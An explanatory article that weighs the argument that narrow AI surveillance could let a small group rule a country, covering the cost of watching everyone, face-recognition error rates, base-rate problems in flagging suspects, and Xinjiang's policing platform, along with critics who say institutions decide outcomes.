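# Concentration of power through narrow AI surveillance: the argument and its critics

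## The claim and its steps

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces on camera footage with police photographs, read social media posts, follow cars from one camera to the next and issue penalties. Some writers on law, computer security and AI risk argue that tools like these, each with a limited job, could let a small group control a whole country even if nobody builds a superintelligence, a machine that outthinks people at everything. Critics answer that such control would still depend on police, officials, courts and political parties, and that these decide what the technology does.

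Concentration of power can mean several things, but in this argument it means that a ruler needs the cooperation or consent of fewer people to govern. For example, a president who can send half the police home without losing control has concentrated power. Gaining new legal powers doesn't count if the president still needs the same army and civil service.

### Why rulers have needed many people

A ruler can't rule alone. He needs people to listen to conversations and report them, make arrests, guard prisoners, keep registers and carry orders to the villages. They all want wages, so many more people have to keep working and paying taxes. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, concluded that a tyrant has "no other power than the power [his subjects] give him".

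Each of these jobs also gives somebody a chance to refuse. An informer can invent his reports, a clerk can lose a file, a soldier can lower his rifle, and a town can hide its harvest from the tax collector. The ruler can punish some of them, but he needs other people to do the punishing, and they can refuse too.

The cost of labour also limits how much people can be watched. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance, which records where a person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, from spying, which records what they said. Both used to be limited by the need for labour. Computers made surveillance cheap, but spying still needed a listener. *AI and Mass Spying*, the version of the essay on his blog, gives two examples. Spyware companies such as NSO Group help governments break into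 phones, but someone still has to sort through the conversations. China could censor posts that contained particular words, but the method was coarse and people got round it easily.

A ruler depends on many people, but he can replace one stubborn clerk, or a hundred. Refusal becomes dangerous to him only when many people refuse at about the same time, which they rarely do. La Boétie thought the first reason for this was custom, and compared subjects to horses that bite the bit at first and later come to like it.

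Moral pressure, as well as the threat of refusal, has restrained the powerful. Britain ended its slave trade at great cost to itself, in large part because of moral pressure at home, although enslaved people had little means of forcing it to. So a ruler who needs hardly anybody won't necessarily be cruel. But moral pressure depends on people being able to speak and meet openly, and surveillance may prevent that too.

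### The chain

The argument gets from cheap cameras to lasting rule by a few in seven links:

1. Watching becomes cheap. Cameras, phones and computers record what people do and say, and software does the looking and reading that used to take a paid watcher.
2. Records yield suspects. Software sorts the records and raises a flag, a mark against a person, message or event, so that the state learns of opponents it had no earlier reason to suspect.
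3. Machines apply penalties. A fine, a travel ban or a locked account follows with little or no work by an official.
4. Opponents cannot organise. Some stay at home because they expect the state to identify them, and the state stops others before they can meet.
5. The ruler needs fewer enforcers, the police officers, soldiers, guards and local officials who carry out coercion.
6. A small group can rule against the wishes of the majority, because it no longer needs much help from that majority.
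7. The arrangement lasts. The people who might have ended it can't find one another or can't act.

The third link is automated enforcement, in which a machine detects a violation, decides on a penalty or restriction, or carries it out, with little or no action by an official. Systems often automate only some of these steps. A speed camera detects the offence, and its software may set the fine, but a person still has to deal with a driver who won't pay. A phone pass that turns red and keeps a station gate shut also carries out the restriction, so no official has to stand at the gate.

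The claim fails if any necessary step fails, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If each of the seven steps has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a reader can find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

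Some links matter more than others, though. If machines never apply penalties (link 3), officers can still apply them by hand, but the saving at link 5 will be smaller. If the arrangement collapses after fifteen years (link 7), the country will still have lived under it for that long. Link 4 is much harder to do without, because once a large crowd has gathered, a ruler needs a great many willing people to face it.

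Several links are also matters of degree. Watching people can become somewhat or enormously cheaper, a list of suspects can be more or less accurate, and surveillance can keep a tenth of would-be protesters at home or nearly all of them. The number of enforcers a ruler can do without also varies. Link 6 is closer to a yes-or-no question of whether the remaining enforcers are few enough for a small group to pay, watch and trust.

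Suppose a country of ten million people has 40,000 police, and software takes over half of their work. That would be a large saving, but the remaining 20,000 officers would have families in the towns they police, and any of them might refuse an order. To govern with 200 trusted guards, the ruler would have to do without 99.5 per cent of the original force. Evidence for link 6 would therefore have to show that AI saves much more police labour than link 5 requires.

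### What counts as narrow

Narrow AI here means AI that does one bounded task, such as matching faces or sorting messages, whether or not the underlying model can do other things. The argument depends on the job the state gives the system. The term used to describe systems that could do only one thing, such as chess programs, but that definition is less useful now that general-purpose language models do much of the message reading.

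The US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which the news site Axios reported in March 2025, fits the definition. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025), AI was to help review the social media of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorism after Hamas's attack on Israel. Whatever else the model could do, its task was to read posts and flag some of them, work for which officials would once have needed many people.

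Other jobs that sound like police work fall outside the definition because they require general reasoning about the world. To hide a police force's failures from outside researchers, for instance, a system would have to foresee their surveys, plan over months and get past the people who object. The narrow claim also assumes that the machines do as they are told, so the danger comes from the people who give the orders. Whether AI systems might come to pursue their own aims is a separate debate.

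Writing on AI risk often points out that limited tools can do great harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, is enough to cause disaster. This argument applies only partly to surveillance, because an attacker with a pathogen needs to succeed once, while a ruler has to keep control of millions of people every day, even when the software makes mistakes.

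The narrow claim is often made alongside a much stronger one, in which far more capable AI replaces the state's whole workforce, including soldiers and clerks, and perhaps most other workers as well. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* goes some way towards the stronger claim. It predicts that AI will help authoritarians in five ways: surveilling people, isolating them from one another, distracting and deceiving them, making them poorer as machines replace their labour, and automating violence.

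The stronger claim also has its own version of the first two links, which requires abilities that tools for matching faces or sorting messages don't have. The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance* quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all electronic communications. He thought it might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people whose words and actions had never shown it.

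The difference matters most for taxes and work. If machines did everything, a ruler could lose the cooperation of the whole population and still have an income. Under the narrow claim, he still depends on people to drive trains, repair cameras and pay taxes, so a general strike would hurt him even if he had every face in the country on file. The narrow claim is easier to believe than the stronger one because it assumes less about the technology, but it also implies that the ruler's opponents have more bargaining power.

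### Who has argued it

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed Ngo about his report on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ngo has also put the narrow argument in a general form. According to the explainer *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, he thinks a ruler who hands the work of keeping control to AI, for example through surveillance, can consolidate power more easily, and that at the extreme this leads to authoritarianism.

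Each time a machine takes over a job of control, the ruler has to keep fewer people loyal. This suggests that narrow AI surveillance would concentrate power, but not by how much, because it doesn't settle how many of those jobs a narrow tool can do. It also does little to explain how this would begin in a country with working laws, which could extend its existing limits on mass surveillance to the new tools.

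Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, sets out the steps in more detail in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), an article for the legal site Lawfare. He describes three ways in which AI law enforcement helps authoritarians. First, a largely automated police force needs far fewer staff, so a commander has fewer officers to win over before he holds a monopoly of force in an area. At the extreme, Tokson writes, one person who controls the system could dominate a place without any human allies.

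His second point concerns the people whom machines would replace. In 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers didn't fire. One soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman who had grabbed it, but he backed down when she asked whether he wasn't ashamed of himself. Tokson argues that a machine would feel no shame and wouldn't report abuses to the press afterwards.

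Third, cheap cameras and drones give a government the deterrent effect of a huge police force without the wages, and they make mass protests and coups harder to organise. Tokson adds that near-total surveillance of an American town could give police probable cause to arrest almost everyone in it, if only for speeding or jaywalking. They could then choose whom to arrest for political reasons.

Only the third of these points is about surveillance itself. The second, and the extreme case of the first, require machines that use force, and Tokson's own examples fall far short of controlling a city. Some Chinese police robots scan crowds for wanted people, but when one finds a match, it follows the person until the police arrive. Others come closer to what the argument requires, because they knock suspects over or fire nets at them. The idea of a single ruler without allies is part of the stronger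 claim.

Tokson is also not quite consistent about how much has already happened. He calls the effects "already visible" in today's systems in the Lawfare article, but "subtle" in the abstract of his longer law-review article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*. In both, he expects them to grow as the technology improves. The Innovator also lists three threats from the Lawfare article, but it omits the point about fewer people and counts the difficulty of organising as a separate threat. Readers who meet the argument second-hand may therefore miss its central point entirely.

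### The case that institutions decide

In its strongest form, the counter-claim is that institutions make the decisions and technology only assists them. A flag alerts an official, but whether anything follows depends on whether he reads it, whether his superior wants an arrest, whether a court would release the prisoner and whether the ruling party would protect an officer who went too far. Tokson himself reports that police in New York and Chicago run networks of thousands of AI cameras, and those cities still have elections and judges. The critic argues that if such different political systems use similar equipment, the equipment doesn't explain the difference between them.

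Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, supply much of the evidence for this view, although they don't say that institutions alone decide the outcome. They point out that any system that scores people needs a threshold above which it flags them. A low threshold flags harmless people, who then learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe, while a high one misses real opponents. Better software doesn't settle which error is preferable, so people in the government have to decide, and they do so with their own careers in mind. Local officials under orders to show stability may suppress alerts, and those under orders to show vigilance may inflate them.

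In two of their cases, officials and gunmen decided the outcome. When depositors in Henan province wanted to protest over a banking scandal in 2022, local officials, not the software, reportedly chose to stop them from travelling by turning their covid health codes red. In Iran, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but women went on breaking them. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed thirty thousand.

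Defenders of the claim answer the general principle by arguing that an institution consists of people, and its power to restrain a ruler comes from what those people can refuse to do. A tool that lets ten officials do the work of a thousand has "only assisted" the ten, but the ruler no longer needs the other 990, so their refusal would not restrain him. The same reasoning applies to Henan, where a small number of officials kept a protest from forming without having to send police to every railway station. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", but the chain of steps can still hold if they are right, because it requires only control that is good enough. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule in some settings, for instance when the state already has a suspect and wants to find him.

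Iran is harder for defenders of the argument to explain. Crowds protested even though the cameras were in place, so link 4 failed. The government then needed armed help to shoot at the protesters, which is just the kind of help it should need less under link 5. Defenders' best reply is that the cameras were used to detect uncovered hair, not organisers, and that fewer people might have protested if the state had searched its citizens' messages for plans to do so.

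## What it costs to watch everyone

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, shows how many people it took to watch a population when people did the work. On 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall fell, it had 91,015 full-time staff (Gieseke, *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*). That was one for about every 180 inhabitants, while the Soviet KGB had one for almost 600 (Münkel, *Staatssicherheit*, 2015). The Stasi also had about 189,000 informers, roughly one East German in a hundred (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008). Staff and informers together came to about one inhabitant in 60, though most informers had other jobs.

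Only some of the full-time staff watched people. In Gieseke's breakdown of 1980s staff by job, 22 per cent were guards, 15 per cent political police officers, 13.6 per cent support staff and 6.7 per cent typists. The payroll also included the shop assistants in the housing estate where the party leaders lived. The breakdown has no separate category for listening, reading and filing. Typists, radio staff and other technical staff made up 17.7 per cent, or about 16,000 people, and adding all the political officers raises the share to about a third. That third is a rough estimate of how much of the work reading software might take over, and it is probably too high, because political officers also had to recruit and meet informers.

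The Stasi could collect far more than it could listen to. Münkel puts the department that tapped domestic telephones at just over 1,000 people. Another 2,900 or so worked on cross-border calls and radio traffic, much of it West German. By the late 1980s the equipment could tap up to 4,000 conversations at once, but the Stasi had far too few people to evaluate them. Listening to 4,000 lines around the clock in eight-hour shifts would have taken 12,000 people, not counting cover for weekends and holidays.

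The Stasi also read mail selectively. Its officers, in postal uniforms, filtered all the mail in 15 sorting offices, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, but they picked letters out by address, handwriting and other outward signs, and read only some of them. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one evaluator could get through about 800 letters a day, a figure that historians doubt. The telephone figures suggest that surveillance was patchier than the BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files, describes. It says the staff and informers made "total surveillance" of East German society possible.

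The cost of labour did limit the Stasi, but only after it had grown exceptionally large. The staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered the growth to stop, citing the economy, cuts to his budget and the small number of young people coming of age. Gieseke finds that the order was only partly obeyed, with annual growth falling from about 4 per cent to under 2 per cent and the total levelling off in 1987.

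### Reading every camera

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI removes this limit. He wrote the essay in March 2026, after the US Department of War penalised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance. He estimates the cost of having a model look at footage from every surveillance camera in the United States, 100 million by his count.

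Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, a small unit of text or image. The estimate runs as follows:

1. One frame every ten seconds makes 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year, for each camera.
2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, each camera produces 3.15 billion tokens a year.
3. At 10 cents per million tokens, reading them costs about $315 per camera.
4. For 100 million cameras, the bill is about $31.5 billion a year, which Dwarkesh rounds to $30 billion.

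The arithmetic is right, and human guards would cost far more. If one guard could watch 20 screens at once, covering those screens for all 168 hours of the week would take 4.2 guards working 40 hours each, so 100 million cameras would need 21 million guards. At $50,000 a year each, their wages would total about $1.05 trillion, more than 30 times the price of the machine.

The estimate depends heavily on how often the model processes a frame. At one frame a minute, the cost falls to $5.3 billion. But a pedestrian covers about 14 metres in ten seconds and 84 metres in a minute, so at the slower rate most people would walk past a camera without appearing in any frame the model processes. The model would still detect a parked van or a crowd gathering in a square. One frame a second would cost $315 billion, and might be necessary to see one person hand something to another.

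A cheaper method is to have simple software in the camera pick out which frames to send to the expensive model, for instance those with people in them. If it flags one frame in a hundred, the expensive model costs $315 million a year at Dwarkesh's original rate. The saving would be large in an empty car park but small in a railway station. The system would also miss anything that the camera software, its weakest part, failed to flag.

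Dwarkesh's estimate covers only the cost of the model's input. The model also has to produce a record of the footage, and sellers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. Short notes would add little to the cost, but a full description of every frame could add a lot. Identifying people is a separate cost. If the model records that a man in a grey coat entered a bank, the state still needs to match his face against a register of photographs to find out who he was.

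### How fast the price falls

A rich country could already afford $31.5 billion, which is about $93 for each inhabitant of the United States. Dwarkesh expects the cost to become trivial because he assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. His $30 billion would then fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He suggests that by 2030, processing the footage from every camera in the country might cost less than remodelling the White House.

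Measurements of this trend vary widely. The research group Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that the price of matching a given test score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), found that it fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Much of that came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. They estimated that better algorithms alone reduced the price by a factor of about three a year.

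These rates lead to very different bills when applied to the same $31.5 billion from 2026:

| Yearly fall in price | Cost in 2028 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
| 5 times | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| 10 times | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| 50 times | $13 million | $5,000 |

The last row is absurd, since $5,000 wouldn't pay for the electricity. A rate measured over a year or two can't simply continue for four.

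There is also reason to expect the price of this particular job to fall more slowly. Price trends of this kind often reflect buyers being able to switch from a large old model to a cheaper, small new one that performs as well. Dwarkesh starts with a model that is already cheap, so less of that saving remains. The studies also measured mostly questions in science, mathematics and programming, and the price of understanding blurred footage of a street at night may not fall at the same rate.

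The disagreement over how fast costs will fall makes little difference to the argument about power, though. Even at the slowest rate in the table, analyzing the footage from every American camera would cost $3.5 billion in 2028, which a large state could easily afford. A faster fall matters more to poorer governments and to a small group that has to pay for surveillance without state money.

### A camera around every neck

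In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how a civilisation might survive if some future invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. One possibility he considered was a system that would watch everybody all the time, including indoors, where street cameras cannot see.

In Bostrom's scheme, each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted sound and pictures to a data centre, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the feed to an officer in a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, everyone in the world could be watched continuously for less than 1 per cent of world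 output.

Bostrom gave the $140 as a condition and didn't claim that anyone could build the system for that amount. At Dwarkesh's prices for 2026, reading one frame every ten seconds from a single camera cost $315 a year, more than twice Bostrom's figure for everything, and each tag has several cameras as well as microphones. Reading one frame a minute cost $53. If prices fall threefold a year, the ten-second version will cost $105 within a year, but that still leaves little of the $140 for the tag, the network and the staff.

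Staffing is the difficult part, because Bostrom's system leaves the final decision to human officers. Suppose each wearer sets off one alarm a month and an officer spends five minutes on it. That takes one hour per wearer per year, so an officer who works 1,700 hours a year can cover 1,700 people. The system would then need about a tenth as many officers per inhabitant as the Stasi had staff. It would need one officer for about 390 people if each wearer set off an alarm every week, and one for 56 if they did so every day. The daily rate would require slightly more officers per inhabitant than the Stasi had staff and informers combined.

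So using software to watch everyone could save nine-tenths of the labour or none of it, depending on how often the software raises an alarm. If real plotters are rare, most alarms will concern harmless people, and staff will still have to check them even if tokens get cheaper.

### Costs outside the sum

Dwarkesh's estimate covers reading footage that the government already has. Many American cameras belong to shops, landlords and households, and some store their footage only on site. A government can buy some kinds of commercial data, but to read every camera it would have to get each owner's consent, compel the owner or break in. Dealing with millions of owners takes people, at least until a few large companies hold most of the footage.

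Storage has become cheaper, but its cost isn't negligible. A camera that records at 2 megabits a second fills about 7.9 terabytes a year. If disks cost $20 a terabyte, keeping a single copy of everything from 100 million cameras requires nearly $16 billion of new disks each year, about half of Dwarkesh's estimate for reading the footage. Keeping only the last month requires $1.3 billion of disks, which the government can reuse. A government that does this can't go back to last year's footage when it becomes interested in someone.

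The network also has to carry the video. If all 100 million cameras sent video at that rate to a central system, that system would have to receive 200 terabits a second. Sending a still image every ten seconds would use far less bandwidth. Running the software inside each camera would too, but many older cameras would need new hardware to do that.

Cameras also break, get dirty and lose their connection. If one in ten needs a visit each year, and a technician makes four visits a day on 220 working days, the network needs about 11,000 technicians. Their wages won't fall tenfold a year. As tokens get cheaper, these costs make up a growing share of the total, so the cost of the whole system falls much more slowly than the price of tokens.

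Finally, the estimates above leave out the cost of the police who would have to act on what the cameras find. A government that knows where every opponent is still needs a way to stop them. Dwarkesh therefore goes too far when he writes that once the technical capacity exists, only the political expectation that "this is not something we do here" stands in the way of an authoritarian surveillance state.

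The first link is strongest where people already produce digital text. At 500 tokens each, the 800 letters that a Stasi evaluator supposedly read in a day come to 400,000 tokens, which cost 4 cents at Dwarkesh's price. If each American sends or receives 100 short messages a day, at 30 tokens each, reading all of them for a year costs about 11 cents per person, or $37 million for the country. A state that can get hold of the messages is hardly limited any more by the labour of reading them.

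The link holds for cameras in rich states that can access the footage, and it is likely to hold for more of them within a few years. It is weakest for the conversations that the Stasi needed informers to hear. Münkel explains that the Stasi wanted informers at pub tables and family parties because people who feared punishment hid their opinions everywhere else. A model can't analyze conversations that nobody records, so to monitor them a state would have to keep its informers, turn people's phones into microphones, or make everyone wear something like Bostrom's tag.

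## How records are turned into suspects

A state that can afford to read every message and camera frame still has to decide whom to arrest. Software is now very good at finding a person whose photograph the police already have. The second link of the argument depends on discovering opponents whom nobody has reported, which is much harder.

### Matching a face

To identify someone from a picture, software finds the face and turns it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar vectors for pictures of the same person. The software compares the vector with that of a stored photograph to get a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) points out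 that the system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy. The owner can also use no threshold and have the software return its best few candidates for an officer to compare by eye.

Face recognition has improved a great deal. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. He also put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people, and in 2026 software could find it from a picture of him in full profile. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), one of the best algorithms in NIST's tests of database searches missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found and gave a false match in 0.1 per cent of searches for people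 who weren't in the database.

These results depend on decent pictures. Grother says a search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has only limited quality problems. Street camera images often fail to meet the last condition. Very small images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can also produce a high similarity score for two different people, so bad footage leads to false matches as well as missed ones.

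False matches also become more likely as the list grows. Suppose software compares a face with each of N photographs separately, and each comparison with a different person has a probability f of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when the result is small. If f is one in a million, a list of 1,000 people gives a false match for 0.1 per cent of passers-by, and a list of 16,800 gives one for 1.7 per cent. With 12 million people on the list, nearly every search would return at least one wrong person, and the average search would return 12. Most algorithms work this way, but NIST notes that a significant minority don't, and some of these adjust their scores so that a longer list doesn't raise the error rate.

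The value of f also depends on who is on the list. Grother reports that one algorithm, at a single threshold, falsely matched about one in 24,000 comparisons between young men from Eastern Europe and about one in 1,550 between young men from West Africa.

London's police keep false alerts very rare in practice. They park camera vans in busy streets and compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of these operations, records a watchlist of about 16,800 people in January. One six-hour operation in Ilford scanned about 18,000 faces and produced 12 alerts, all correct, and seven arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces, or about four per million. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* describes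 another of the force's reports, which listed ten false alerts, eight of them for black people. The force called that sample too small to judge. These figures don't include wanted people who walked past unnoticed.

The British Transport Police had much worse results at London railway stations. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), they scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. That is about three false alerts per million faces, close to the Metropolitan Police's rate, although one alert is too few to give a reliable rate. The software may have been just as accurate at the stations, but few people on the list seem to have walked past the cameras. Whether most alerts are right can depend on the base rate, which is the share of people who really belong to the group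 the police want.

### Joining the records

A matched face gives the police a name and an identity number. Phone contracts, bank accounts, car registrations and electricity meters can carry the same number, so a state that requires it for all of them can join the records into one file. The state can then check things that no single record shows, such as whether the person driving a car is its registered owner.

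The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang used during a campaign against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims that began in late 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) draws on a Berlin security company's reverse engineering of a copy of the app officials used to access the platform. The researchers could examine the app's code, forms and menus but couldn't log in, and the central system remained "largely a black box".

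The platform collected data from cameras, some of which had facial recognition or night vision, and from sensors that picked up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also received data from checkpoints and the gates of schools and housing estates. It tracked electricity use and visits to petrol stations, and seems to have used data on parcel deliveries, including X-ray images of the contents. Officials who visited people's homes entered other details, such as the colour of a car and a person's height in centimetres. The platform filed everything under the person's national identity card number.

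The platform then flagged people whose behaviour its designers considered abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, leaving their home district without police permission, staying abroad "too long" or using more electricity than usual. It also flagged phones, identity cards and vehicles it could no longer track. The app listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and prompted officers to investigate people whose relatives had obtained a new phone number. Avoiding the front door and donating to a mosque also counted as suspicious. Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of these behaviours had no clear connection with terrorism.

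### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, secret documents that journalists published in November 2019, record what happened to the people on the platform's lists. Some of the lists came from searches simple enough for an ordinary database query. The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times since September 2015. The committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

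The Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June in four southern prefectures with about ten million residents. That week the platform sent local officials the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious. The officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to "education and training", the government's name for its indoctrination camps. They held 706 on criminal charges, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance, and couldn't detain another 5,508 for the time being. About two-thirds of the people on the list were therefore in camps or criminal detention by the time the committee reported. These figures leave 419 people unexplained, and the totals for the four prefectures don't quite match the overall number.

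The checks also exposed faults in the combined data. Some people had moved away, some phones weren't registered in their users' real names, and some people were using dead people's identity cards. The committee called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them, rather than treating such cases as a reason to doubt the platform.

*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) ordered officials to put anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion into "concentrated training" while screening continued. Localities had three days to report their results. Anyone wrongly flagged therefore went to a camp unless somebody cleared them quickly.

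### Rules or predictions

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to work by simple "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating a driver who isn't the car's registered owner. It couldn't tell how far the central system also used more advanced methods. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the platform with five other AI systems, and includes only systems with credible evidence of machine learning or other advanced statistics. Both descriptions can be right, because a system that needs machine learning to recognise faces still needs only a rule written by an official to treat a borrowed phone as suspicious.

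The documents therefore suggest that simple rules, rather than learned predictions, drove many of the detentions, although a hidden scoring model remains possible. This weakens the claim that AI is what makes mass repression feasible. Xinjiang's authorities could fill camps using linked records and officials with orders to detain, without software that predicts who will rebel. Sania and colleagues also argue that centralising administrative data helps authoritarian practices, as do users who fail to carry out the human checks meant to restrain a system.

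The case is weaker evidence of what better software could do for a ruler who wants to find a few thousand organisers and leave everybody else at work. Rules based on electricity use are a poor way to find organisers. A language model that reads messages could flag a plan for a march directly, if the organisers wrote it down and the state could obtain it. Training a model to predict who will become an organiser is harder, because there are few confirmed examples to learn from. If the police use past arrests as examples, the model learns to predict whom the police tend to arrest, including people they arrest by mistake.

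### Marking what is rare

Engineers sometimes get around the shortage of examples by training camera software only on what is ordinary. In this method, called video anomaly detection, a model is trained on a large amount of footage from one place and then gives a high score to anything that differs from it. Anna Gielas, a historian of science, describes the method in an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs. A crowd surging towards the edge of a railway platform at 7:35 in the morning is the usual commute, but one person drifting towards the same edge at noon is an anomaly.

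An anomaly score measures how rare an event is, not how dangerous it is. A wedding party, a broken-down van and a man having a seizure may all look unusual, while six people entering a block of flats to plan a strike look like anyone else coming home. If protesters gathered in a square every day and engineers retrained the model on that footage, it would learn to treat the protest as normal.

Gielas also describes how police arrived with guns drawn while Taki Allen, a Baltimore teenager, was eating Doritos outside his school, because surveillance software had mistaken the snack for a gun. The incident shows how much harm a false positive can do when armed officers act on it quickly. It isn't an example of anomaly detection failing, since the software was designed to detect a particular object.

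### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 10,000 organise opposition to the government. Software flags 90 per cent of the organisers and 1 per cent of everybody else. The results are as follows:

1. It flags 9,000 organisers and misses 1,000.
2. It flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 other adults.
3. Of the 108,900 people it flags, 9,000 are organisers, or about 8 per cent.

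Eleven out of twelve people the software flags are harmless, even though it correctly ignores 99 per cent of harmless people. There are so many harmless people that the 1 per cent it wrongly flags outnumber all the organisers by ten to one.

The list is still useful to a ruler because organisers are much more common on it than in the population, where they make up one adult in 1,000. Questioning all 108,900 people on it for eight hours each would take 871,200 hours, which is a year's work for about 512 officers at 1,700 hours each. Questioning every adult would take 47,000 officers, so in this example the software cuts the interviewing by 99 per cent.

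If the government wanted every interview done within three days, as with the reports in Xinjiang, each officer could question three people, so the government would need 36,300 officers.

Questioning the people on the list also produces errors. Suppose the officers recognise 90 per cent of the organisers they meet and clear 90 per cent of the harmless people. They are left with 8,100 organisers and 9,990 harmless people, so more than half of the remaining suspects are innocent. A government could avoid the interviews by detaining everyone on the list, but it would need about 22,900 guards for the 108,900 detainees, assuming one guard on duty for every 20 prisoners and 4.2 guards to cover each post around the clock. That is 45 times the number of officers needed to question them over a year. Gielas's claim that dictatorship "increasingly requires only a purchase order" leaves out the interviewers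 and the guards.

The 90 and 1 per cent figures are invented, and the error rates for face recognition are not a good substitute. NIST can check a face match because it knows who is in each picture. No one has a reliable list of a country's secret organisers to test software against, and the police may never find out whether a person they released was an organiser.

### Choosing which mistake to make

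Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that better engineering can't remove it, partly because real threats are rare and citizens adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. The table shows three possible settings for the imaginary country, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right | Officers to question everyone in a year |
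|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 499,500 | 2% | 2,397 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% | 512 |
| High | 5,000 | 9,990 | 33% | 71 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that some error will remain, but better software could still make the dilemma much less severe. If it found 90 per cent of the organisers and flagged only 0.01 per cent of other people, it would flag 999 harmless adults, and nine in ten flags would be correct. Whether software could be that accurate depends largely on how well the organisers hide.

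False matches and missed matches don't affect officials equally, and this influences where they set the threshold. British police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs. NPL (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, explains that such a search generally has two settings, the number of candidates returned and the threshold for a match. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the laboratory found the system police were using gave false positives in 5.5 per cent of searches for black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people.

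Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully lobbied to use this system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An investigator loses some time on a wrong lead, while the person it points to may have to prove his innocence. The government says in its summary of the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v5.5* that trained users check results by hand, and that it has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups.

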